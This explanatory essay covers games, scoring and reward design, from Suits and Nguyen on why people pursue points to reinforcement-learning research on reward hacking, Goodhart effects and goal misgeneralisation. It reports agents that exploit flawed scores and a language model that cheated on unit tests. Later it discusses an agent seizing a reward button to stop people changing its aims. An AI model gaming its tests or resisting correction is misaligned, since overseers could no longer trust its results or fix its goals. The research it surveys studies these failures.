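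Competence is close to learning progress, though a player can also feel competent at something she mastered long ago. Autonomy differs from empowerment, because a player following orders may have many effective actions available and still not feel that the choice is hers. None of the four formulas covers relatedness, which could help explain why people keep playing a familiar game with friends.

Under the theory, points can still satisfy a player's need for competence even if they are not her goal, because beating her previous best is evidence that she is improving. The 2006 findings relied largely on players' own reports, which show what correlates with enjoyment more clearly than what causes it.

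The theory also does not treat outside goals as necessarily harmful. In the monster experiment, people told to learn did better on average than people with no set goal. Ten and colleagues believed this was partly because the instruction gave learners an aim but left them free to choose what to practise and to make mistakes.

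## The view that players choose their own goals and can set the score aside

A person may start a game out of curiosity or for company, but once it begins she usually tries to win. Some philosophers think that she chooses to adopt the game's goal, including scoring points, and can drop it when she stops playing. If they are right, the question of whether people pursue the score has no simple answer, because the same person may care about it intensely for an hour and not at all afterwards.

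### What makes something a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein famously held that no common thread links all games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978, third edition 2014), the philosopher Bernard Suits disagreed, and defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, sets out the full definition as three conditions ("lusory" comes from the Latin for "play"):

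- Prelusory goal: the player tries to bring about some state of affairs, which we can describe without mentioning how she is allowed to do it. In basketball, it is the ball going through the hoop.
- Constitutive rules: the rules forbid efficient ways of doing this and leave less efficient ones. A basketball player can't bring a ladder or run with the ball under her arm.
- Lusory attitude: the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

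The third condition explains why people accept the second. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits wrote that adding needless obstacles outside games is "a decidedly irrational thing to do". For example, someone who only wanted to be at the finish line of a marathon would take a taxi.

The definition fits racing games, platform games and most of the Atari games that researchers use, but it probably doesn't cover everything people call a game. Some story-based computer games, such as *The Stanley Parable*, seem to have no obstacles.

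### Is the looping boat playing?

Whether the CoastRunners agent was playing badly, playing a different game or not playing at all depends on which of Suits's conditions we apply.

Suits distinguished several kinds of people who fail to play a game properly. *Cheats might break the rules, but spoilsports throw them away completely* explains that a cheat recognises the goal but not the rules, and a spoilsport recognises neither. Suits's trifler keeps to the rules but ignores the goal, like someone who makes legal chess moves to arrange the pieces in a pattern. If the goal is to finish the race ahead of the other boats, the boat behaves like a trifler. It can't be a cheat, because it does only what the software allows. Suits also held that a cheat cannot really win, and *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports* (MacRae, 2023) attributes the persistence of this idea among philosophers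 mainly to his influence. We can't disqualify the boat's score on those grounds, because the agent earned every point within the rules.

If the goal is a large number on the counter, the rules exclude quicker methods, such as editing the number in the computer's memory. The agent steering the boat plays this game very well. People also play games like this, as the five Mario players with the turtle shell did. A person who circled the lagoon for points would be playing a different game with the same software.

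By the third condition, the agent wasn't playing a game at all, because it had no other means available and so accepted no restriction. A basketball player, by contrast, could fetch a ladder but chooses not to. But an agent that won every race would also fail this condition, so the condition can't explain what was wrong with the looping. The looping was a problem because OpenAI's team wanted the agent to play one game but rewarded it for playing another.

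### Caring about points for an evening

In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits, and he developed the argument in his book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He describes friends opening a new board game and sorting the tokens into piles. The rule book tells them that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them wanted green tokens before, but they may try hard to get them during the game, and afterwards they sweep them into a plastic bag and forget them. Nguyen calls such a goal a disposable end. The board game designer Reiner Knizia has said that the scoring system is his most important resource because it creates the players' motivations.

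People can take up a disposable end for two reasons. In achievement play, a person wants to win, for its own sake or for what it brings, such as money. In striving play, she takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. She may enjoy the struggle itself or want something that follows from it, such as better health.

Nguyen's main example of striving play is his own racquetball. He and his wife are evenly matched, and he tries hard to beat her during each game. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, an achievement player in his position should accept, but Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would make the games one-sided.

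We can describe this as one choice inside another:

- During a game, choose the moves most likely to win.
- Between games, choose the game most worth playing.

Suppose he wins half of the games now and the couple rate their evenings 8 out of 10. After the lessons he would win nine games in ten, but their rating would drop to 4. He should turn down the lessons, though he should still try to win every game he plays. So the score can be the right goal during a game even when it is the wrong reason to play.

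Party games show the difference more clearly. In one, everyone puts a paper bag over their head and tries to pull off the others' bags. The last person with a bag on has won, and the best part is watching her stumble around until she realises it. Nguyen uses the term "stupid games" for games in which failing is the most fun, but only if people are really trying to succeed. An achievement player, who only wants to win, would miss the point of playing them.

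A striving player also has to put her larger purpose out of mind while she plays. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so that he could bankrupt his father again. Much like the CoastRunners agent, the boy was putting off the end of the game to keep collecting something he liked. If adults reasoned like this, they would avoid winning moves in chess to make the game last, and could never be fully absorbed in trying to win.

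Players still keep their larger purpose during a game. Someone playing Super Mario Kart wants to win the race, but she occasionally checks whether she is having fun, and she will stop at once if a fire alarm goes off. Nguyen calls this layered agency, meaning a temporary set of aims inside a person's lasting ones. An agent trained on the score has only the temporary aims, and the people who chose the game and can stop the training supply the lasting ones.

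### Are temporary goals real, and does everyone have them?

Nguyen argues that players can really want points while they play. One could object that they only pretend or imagine that they do, just as nobody really wants to rescue the princess in Super Mario Bros., because she doesn't exist. Nguyen replies that a player can have both the make-believe goal of rescuing her and the goal of winning, which really happens and takes real skill. Some players ignore the story and just want a new high score. While they play, that aim directs what they do and determines which of their moves were mistakes.

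Another philosopher, Elijah Millgram, argued that people can't acquire a genuine desire just because it would be useful to have. He imagined a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want a sunroof, so that he can sell sunroofs with enthusiasm. If he loses the job and is then offered a sunroof at a discount, he will remember why he took the pill and won't buy it. Nguyen accepts this about the salesman, who benefits just from having the desire. But a player benefits only if she acts on her desire, because she can't experience the struggle of playing unless she tries to win. So her reason for wanting to win is also a reason to try to win.

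Committed competitors are a more serious problem for this view. Professional poker players want money, Olympic athletes want honour, and many amateurs simply want to win. *Games*, a review of the 2020 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, is by someone who usually plays competitively and who asks what the point of playing would be if not winning.

Nguyen accepts that such people pursue winning itself, and he calls them achievement players. He says one person can play for winning and for the struggle at once, as he does in poker, where he also plays for the money. Even a pure achievement player loses interest in green tokens when the game ends, because her lasting aim is to win games, whatever winning involves. Hard training doesn't prove that someone is an achievement player either, since chess and Go become more interesting as a player improves.

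This answer is enough to defend the claim that striving play exists. It also means accepting that winning is a lasting goal for some people, and Nguyen's examples don't show how many. Researchers couldn't find out by watching people play, because both kinds of player try to win. They would have to study choices outside the game, such as whether people accept lessons that would make their matches less even.

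### The goals people invent

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz that found something like Suits's unnecessary obstacles in children's play. Children fetched particular items from a room efficiently when adults asked them to, but added seemingly pointless steps, such as following a pattern on the floor, when asked to do the same task playfully. The extra steps are wasteful if the goal is to get the item, but make sense if the child has set herself a harder goal.

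People can also become attached to a goal they chose more or less arbitrarily. Molinaro and Collins describe studies in which participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they planned a route, a disruption moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been faster, but they typically kept to their first choice. They may have been committed to that goal, or may just have wanted to avoid making a new plan.

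Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied what kinds of goals people invent. They mention a case, reported by Chu and colleagues, of a man who set out to park in every space in a grocery store's car park. In their own study, they placed participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to propose a single-player game and a way to score it. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to count points, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends.

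In one participant's game, the player throws a ball at a wall and catches it. In plain words, the program is:

1. Wait until the player is holding a ball.
2. Check that she throws it and that it touches a wall.
3. Check that she then catches it or touches it.
4. Each time these things happen in order, add 1 point.

If she throws the ball five times, hits the wall with three throws and catches two of those, she gets 2 points. The program calculates a reward from her behaviour, as a console does for an Atari agent, but a player made up the rule.

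Such a program can also have loopholes. For example, a player could score rapidly by standing next to the wall and making tiny throws. A person who found this dull could add a rule about where to stand. One participant included a similar rule in a game where the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

The games combined familiar parts with original ones. The five most common program structures accounted for 47.5% of all uses, but half of the 126 structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks. A few also threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

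Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. They damaged copies of the human programs by replacing random parts, and trained the model to rate the originals higher than the copies. The model then repeatedly altered and recombined programs, keeping the highest-rated one of each kind. Some of its games were of the same general kind as a human game (matched), and others were of kinds no participant had proposed (unmatched).

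A separate group of 100 people rated human, matched and unmatched games without knowing which were which. The table gives the estimated differences in ratings, with standard errors, after allowing for differences between raters and between individual games. A positive number means the raters rated the human games higher.

| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.40 ± 0.28 |
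| Fun to play | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 1.02 ± 0.27 |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 ± 0.25 | 0.89 ± 0.26 |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33 |
| Creative | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.17 |
| Difficult | −0.20 ± 0.36 | −0.19 ± 0.36 |

The raters did not reliably distinguish the matched games from the human ones on any of the seven qualities, but they rated the unmatched games clearly lower on the first four. One unmatched game awarded points for stacking blocks and subtracted four points for each golf ball that landed in a bin, two largely unrelated activities.

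The result for matched games is weaker than it may sound, because raters often disagreed and the standard errors do not rule out a moderate human advantage. The model also did best when its games resembled kinds people had already invented. Its internal rating was an imperfect proxy, because people found the games it rated higher more human-like and more fun but less creative.

The study shows that people readily invent goals precise enough for a computer to score. But participants had to propose a game with a score, so the study can't show how often they would choose to keep score. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school.

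### When the measure replaces the value

Schools still use a number, the grade average, to measure how well students are doing. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) examines what happens when people adopt such numbers as their own goals. Nguyen defines value capture as a process that begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simpler version of those values, often a number, and they let it dominate their decisions without adapting it.

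His opening example is a couple who went on holiday in Europe with a relative of his. They wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't give them enough steps.

A person can use a step count without value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may aim for a daily number because it is easier to follow than a vague idea of health. If she checks after a few months whether she feels better, and changes the target if she doesn't, she is using the number as a proxy and still controls it. She has been captured if she keeps chasing steps while her knees hurt. She may not notice, because people can keep describing their values in the old way while applying a new standard. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count.

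Nguyen's best evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to think about what sort of legal education they wanted, and schools pursued different missions. Afterwards, most schools changed their admissions and teaching to do well in the rankings. Nguyen doesn't count this as a clear case of value capture, because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had to respond even if their values hadn't changed.

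He thinks the applicants are a clearer case. In online discussions, most seemed to care about the rankings directly and to assume the top-ranked school was the best. But employers care about rankings too, so it is hard to tell from these discussions how many applicants had changed their values and how many were sensibly thinking about jobs.

Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation a ready-made measure provides, but they can't adjust the measure to suit themselves. Institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so they leave out local detail. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could say how big one was. Acres are much easier for distant officials to manage, but they don't measure how many people the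 land can feed.

In *The Score* (January 2026), Nguyen takes up a question that follows from his two lines of work. He asks why scoring systems bring "so much joy and fluidity and play" in games but are deadening in institutions, as quoted in Henderson's *The games we want to be playing*. Nguyen had felt the deadening effect himself when he chased publications in top-ranked philosophy journals. He recalls in 99% Invisible's *The Score* that he became so bored with his own writing that he nearly quit, but went back to following his curiosity instead.

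Nguyen distinguishes games from institutional scoring mainly by choice, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026). People opt into games and can step back afterwards to ask whether the games were worth playing, whereas institutional scores are often compulsory and hard to escape.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp doubts that games are so different from the rest of life, since people also take up knitting or kickboxing for health or company and become absorbed in them. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, she argues that human aims are fluid in general, which makes games look more like life and both look riskier. Nguyen, in *Games Unlike Life*, replies that games are distinctive because they regulate which reasons pass between the game and ordinary life.

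Nguyen's experience of rock climbing suggests that a score can take over even in a hobby, but also that a player can set it aside. He began by trying to move up the sport's standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. Unlike a law school, which can't replace its ranking in the same way, he was free to change his goal. He started choosing elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could.

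An agent trained only on a score can't undergo value capture, because it had no richer value to begin with, but the people who train it can if they start to treat a rising score as success without looking at what the agent does. OpenAI's team avoided this with CoastRunners by watching how the boat raced as well as its score.

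## When does maximising the score also achieve the goal?

OpenAI's team watched its boat and saw that it wasn't racing. Sometimes we can predict such a failure before training by calculating the return each way of playing would earn.

Take an invented boat race in which the person who sets the task wants the boat to finish. The agent has two options:

- Loop: circle a lagoon for ever, collecting 3 points at the end of every 30 steps.
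- Race: pass 20 targets, one every 15 steps, for 1 point each, and cross the finish line at step 300 for a bonus of B points. The game then ends.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after t steps counts for 0.99 to the power of t. The parts are then worth

loop = 3 × (0.99³⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ + 0.99⁹⁰ + …) = 3 × 0.740 / (1 − 0.740) ≈ 8.5

targets = 0.99¹⁵ + 0.99³⁰ + … + 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.860 × (1 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.860) ≈ 5.8

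finish = 0.99³⁰⁰ × B ≈ 0.049B

Racing is the better option only if 5.8 + 0.049B is more than 8.5, so B has to exceed about 55. That is nearly three times as many points as all the targets on the course. The answer also depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Loop | Targets | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.26 | none |
| 0.99 | 8.5 | 5.8 | about 55 |
| 0.999 | 98.5 | 17.1 | about 110 |

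A patient agent needs a bigger bonus to race because the loop keeps giving points after the race would have ended. A very impatient agent races without any bonus, but only because the first target comes sooner than the loop's first points.

Even a score that ranks finished games correctly can fail as an objective if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the game always stops at step 300 and the bonus is 20 points. Racing then scores 40 and looping scores 30, so the final scores rank the two correctly. But with a discount factor of 0.99, looping has a return of 8.1 and racing only 6.8, so the agent loops.

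### Paying for progress

A designer could reward the agent for getting closer to the finish instead of raising the bonus. Klassen (2016) uses a bicycle to show how this can go wrong, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this forever, it can earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

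Klassen also quotes a real case that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each situation a number Φ (phi), called its potential, which measures how far along the agent is. For a boat, Φ could be minus the distance left to the finish. At each step, the agent receives its usual reward plus

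extra reward = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

To see why this works, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting them as usual:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel, however long the game lasts. The designer sets Φ to zero wherever a game ends, so the total for a finished game is −Φ₀. If the game never ends, the discount shrinks the remaining term towards zero, and the total is again −Φ₀. This number depends only on where the agent started, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change how the policies rank.

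An agent therefore gains nothing by looping, although a single step of a loop can still earn a positive extra reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the boat is three squares from the finish. It earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 for moving one square closer and 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 for moving back, for a discounted total of 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. Staying where it was for two steps would have earned the same total, 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.57. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that individual moves around a loop may earn a positive extra reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

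The method, called potential-based shaping, would not fix the invented boat race, because it preserves whichever policy was best before. If the bonus is below 55, that policy is to loop. The method is useful when the reward already ranks policies correctly but is too sparse to learn from, as when the only reward is a single point for finishing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the game, a designer cannot be sure that any other form of extra reward for moving between situations will preserve the best policy.

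Shaping can still make learning better or worse. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its first estimates of the return. So the designer in effect gives the agent an initial guess, and a bad guess can slow learning.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on small grids where the agent sees only nearby squares. They also tried a bonus that rewarded steps towards the goal without penalising steps away from it. With this bonus, going back and forth between two squares was worth about 2, while reaching the goal was worth less than 1. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with the bonus.

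Potential-based shaping helped agents cross a grid containing lava when the potential was based on the length of the shortest open path. A potential based on straight-line distance didn't help, and it led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. Stepping into lava ends the game, and the potential has to be zero when the game ends, so an agent halfway to the goal got about 0.5 for jumping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. Dying is still never the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way and a dead agent misses the reward for reaching the goal, but the agent has to play for a while before it learns this.

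### Proxies that can never mislead

Potential-based shaping guarantees that the new reward agrees with the old one. A game's score carries no such guarantee, so it would be useful to know which proxies are safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B)

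where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under each reward. If one reward is the proxy and the other expresses the intended goal, an agent could improve by the proxy while getting worse at the goal. The rewards are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, the rewards are unhackable. Two plans she values equally may earn different rewards, but a plan she values less never earns more than one she values more. If she rewards it only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which she would prefer.

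The safe case depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose instead that it can clean a room with some probability. Under plan A, it has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic and cleans nothing else. Under plan B, it always cleans the kitchen and has a 40% chance of cleaning the attic. The proxy, which counts only the attic, scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, but to the owner A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1.4.

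Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, almost any two rewards are hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return.

The proof is easiest to follow for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to one policy. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never disagree, and consider mixtures of a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Under each reward, any other policy P is worth the same as some mixture of these two. Suppose the matching mixture has a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward but only a 40% chance under the proxy. Then a 50% mixture is worse than P under the true reward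 and better than P under the proxy, which is a disagreement. So the percentages must match for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result, with a harder argument, for agents that make a new random choice at each step.

Restricting the policies can change this. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The policies that never choose at random form such a set, as long as the game has a finite number of situations and actions. But it doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that nearly always take their preferred action and occasionally try another, because both sets still contain enough slight variations for the proof to work.

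This strong result relies on a very strict definition, which counts a disagreement between any two policies, even ones that no agent would ever learn. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue that policy. They caution that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, and suggest that later work should account for how likely training is to reach the policies being compared.

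*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition of a hackable proxy, which starts from a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. CoastRunners fits this definition if the base policy is ordinary human play, because the agent that maximised points raced worse than people do.

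### Good in ordinary play, bad at the maximum

We can learn little about the highest possible score from a correlation across ordinary play. Suppose an agent in a three-minute game can race, circle for targets or do nothing. Racing earns 1 point a minute and circling earns 2, but the person who set the task cares only about how long the agent races.

At first the agent mostly does nothing, and it can gain points by doing more of both activities. Suppose it increases the time spent on each in proportion to the points it earns per minute. By the time it has no idle minutes left, it races for 1 minute and circles for 2, which earns 5 points. Until then, its racing time rises with its score. After that, it can raise its score only by replacing racing with circling, and it ends up circling for all 3 minutes and earning 6 points.

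*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) generalises this explanation. It represents a policy as a point in a many-dimensional space, according to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Each reward is a direction in that space, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the shape and follows the proxy also improves on the true reward at first. When it reaches a side, it has to turn, and the new direction may take it away from the goal. In the three-minute game, the time limit is one of these sides.

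A smaller angle between the points and the goal makes this less likely. If racing earned 2 points a minute and circling earned 1, the agent would reach the time limit with 2 minutes of racing, then replace the circling with more racing. The angle is about 27 degrees in this version and 63 in the first.

Karwowski and colleagues tested small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly chosen rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. Because the rewards were random, we can't use this figure to estimate how often the scores of real games would fail, but it suggests that the problem can arise without an unusual game or a careless designer.

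They also worked out when to stop training. If the designer knows the largest possible angle θ between the two rewards, the agent should stop once

gain in proxy return / change in behaviour < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

where the size is the length of the proxy's arrow in that space. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it cost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. The three-minute game shows where the loss comes from. When racing pays better, a designer who knows only that the angle is at most 27 degrees has to stop the agent at 2 minutes of racing, although it would have gone on to 3. The designer also has to have some idea of the angle, and so of how far the proxy is from a goal that may be hard to measure.

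Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied more realistic tasks. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood sugar control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

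In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that the others never had to brake. Suppose there are ten cars, all doing 50 miles an hour if the last one merges. If it stops instead and the other nine do 60, the average rises to 54, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

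A designer who tested only small networks would have seen the reward and the goal improve together and had no warning. When Pan and colleagues compared individual runs of a trained agent, the proxy and the true reward still had a strong positive correlation in most of the nine cases. So a high correlation, even one measured after training, doesn't guarantee that a proxy is safe.

In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints, so in this case the flawed reward worked. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or making progress.

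### The right score and the wrong lesson

All of these failures come from a reward that differs from the goal, but an agent can also fail when the two match exactly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. Collecting the coin is the goal and the only source of reward.

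In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

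Each agent had one part that chose its actions and another that estimated its future return. The estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it, leaving the area where their estimated return was highest. Apparently, the part that estimated return had learned to associate the wall with high return, while the part that chose actions had learned simply to go right.

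The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal its reward was meant to encourage. It differs from reward hacking because the agent's reward is low. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave no basis for deciding whether this was a mistake, because the reward had never separated colour from shape.

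More varied training helps a great deal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also correctly pursued the coin when it kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there. These remedies address a known ambiguity, though, and a designer who hasn't noticed that the coin is always on the right won't think of moving it.

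The same kind of problem occurs in older games. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compared people and agents on easier versions of Atari games, testing the agents on about 30 changes to 17 games. In one version of Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken can walk across. In Frostbite, the ice floes stop moving, and in Kangaroo, where a mother has to climb to her child, the monkeys that attack her are gone. Every type of agent did worse overall on the changed games. People improved on 13 of the 15 games they played. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, perhaps because they were tired or had memorised a safe route.

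The best of the standard agents, IMPALA, stayed above the human benchmark on average but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with new colours, but most failed when the game's mechanics changed. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that reward without the right built-in assumptions is not enough to produce an agent that understands its task.

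The comparison favours people in one respect, because they played each new version for 15 minutes and could adapt as they went, while the agents had finished learning. A falling score also isn't enough to tell us what an agent was trying to do. The Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle may still have been trying to return the ball after losing its best clue to where the ball was going. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents still played skilfully but went to the wrong place. In Kangaroo, the original game awards points for punching monkeys, so an agent that prefers fighting to rescuing the child may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

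### Do trained agents want reward?

The CoinRun agents didn't pursue their reward when running right was no longer a reliable way to get it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should expect this, and that researchers are wrong to assume a trained agent is trying to get reward at all. He limits the argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. These methods adjust a network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Langosco and colleagues used one of them to train the CoinRun agents.

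Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was happening in the robot's network at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so, because thoughts about the button have never led to reward. Reward, in Turner's phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", but it doesn't automatically become the agent's aim.

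One objection is that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want food, love and other things that used to accompany having descendants. Another objection is that some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest return eventually. Turner answers that the proofs assume an agent that explores far more than a real one could. Most people, for example, don't try every addictive drug, as they would have to if they tried everything once.

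Byrnes described the danger that an agent might seize a reward button for the sake of the reward. If Turner is right, that might never happen. His colleague Quintin Pope added that the agent might still try to control the button to stop people from using it to change its aims.

Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagreed with him in conversation and again after receiving the essay. One commenter suggested that Turner and Bengio were talking about different things, since training can search for a policy with high reward without producing a policy that aims at reward. Turner thought Bengio was making the stronger claim that trained agents will by default maximise reward even in situations unlike their training.

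Olli Järviniemi, who had reviewed the essay favourably, later added that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely. His example was Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic language model that had cheated on unit tests, which are programs that check whether code works. He still agreed that reward-seeking isn't true by definition, and that anyone who predicts it has to argue for it. The cheating is hard to interpret because, as long as passing tests earns reward, a model that has learned to make tests pass behaves just like one that seeks reward. Researchers could tell the two apart only where the tests pass and no reward follows, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

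The argument is also weaker for agents that plan. MuZero chooses moves by predicting the rewards that would follow, so reward enters its decisions directly. But such an agent still relies on predictions it learned in training. If those predictions placed reward at the wall and not at the coin, as the CoinRun agents' estimates did, the agent would plan a route to the wall.

Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and instead think about which habits and aims each reward will strengthen. A bad score can still do harm, because an agent that happens to earn points by circling a lagoon will circle it more often, whether or not points ever become its aim.

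## Do people learn from points?

People can learn from points, and wanting points can make them work harder, but either effect can occur without the other. Psychologists have mostly tested these effects separately, on tasks much simpler than a video game. To study learning, they compare people who get points for a right answer with people who see only a picture that stands for success.

### Points and pictures

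Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, had students learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct press produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, students first saw two abstract patterns, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". A correct press then produced the goal pattern without its label. The pattern meant nothing in itself, so students could learn from it only if they remembered which pattern was the goal.

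Someone who pressed keys at random would be right a third of the time. The students did much better than that:

| Goal patterns | Students | Correct with points | Correct with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

People can learn from an outcome that counts only because of their current goal, but less well than from points. Most of this difference disappears if the goal stays the same.

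Molinaro and Collins tested three explanations for why students learned worse from goal patterns than from points. The first was that students might have forgotten which pattern was the goal, so the researchers had them press a separate key whenever they got points or a goal pattern. Mistakes were very rare and did not predict who learned badly from patterns. The second was that a new goal takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The gap was smaller when the goal patterns stayed fixed, which supports this explanation, although those students also had time to get used to their goal.

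The third explanation is that the patterns felt less rewarding than points. On a scale from 1 to 5, students in the first experiment rated getting points at 3.69 and getting goal patterns at 3.49, and the second group's ratings differed by about as much. When the goal was fixed, students had almost no preference between the two patterns at the start, but by the end they rated the goal pattern 0.65 higher than the other.

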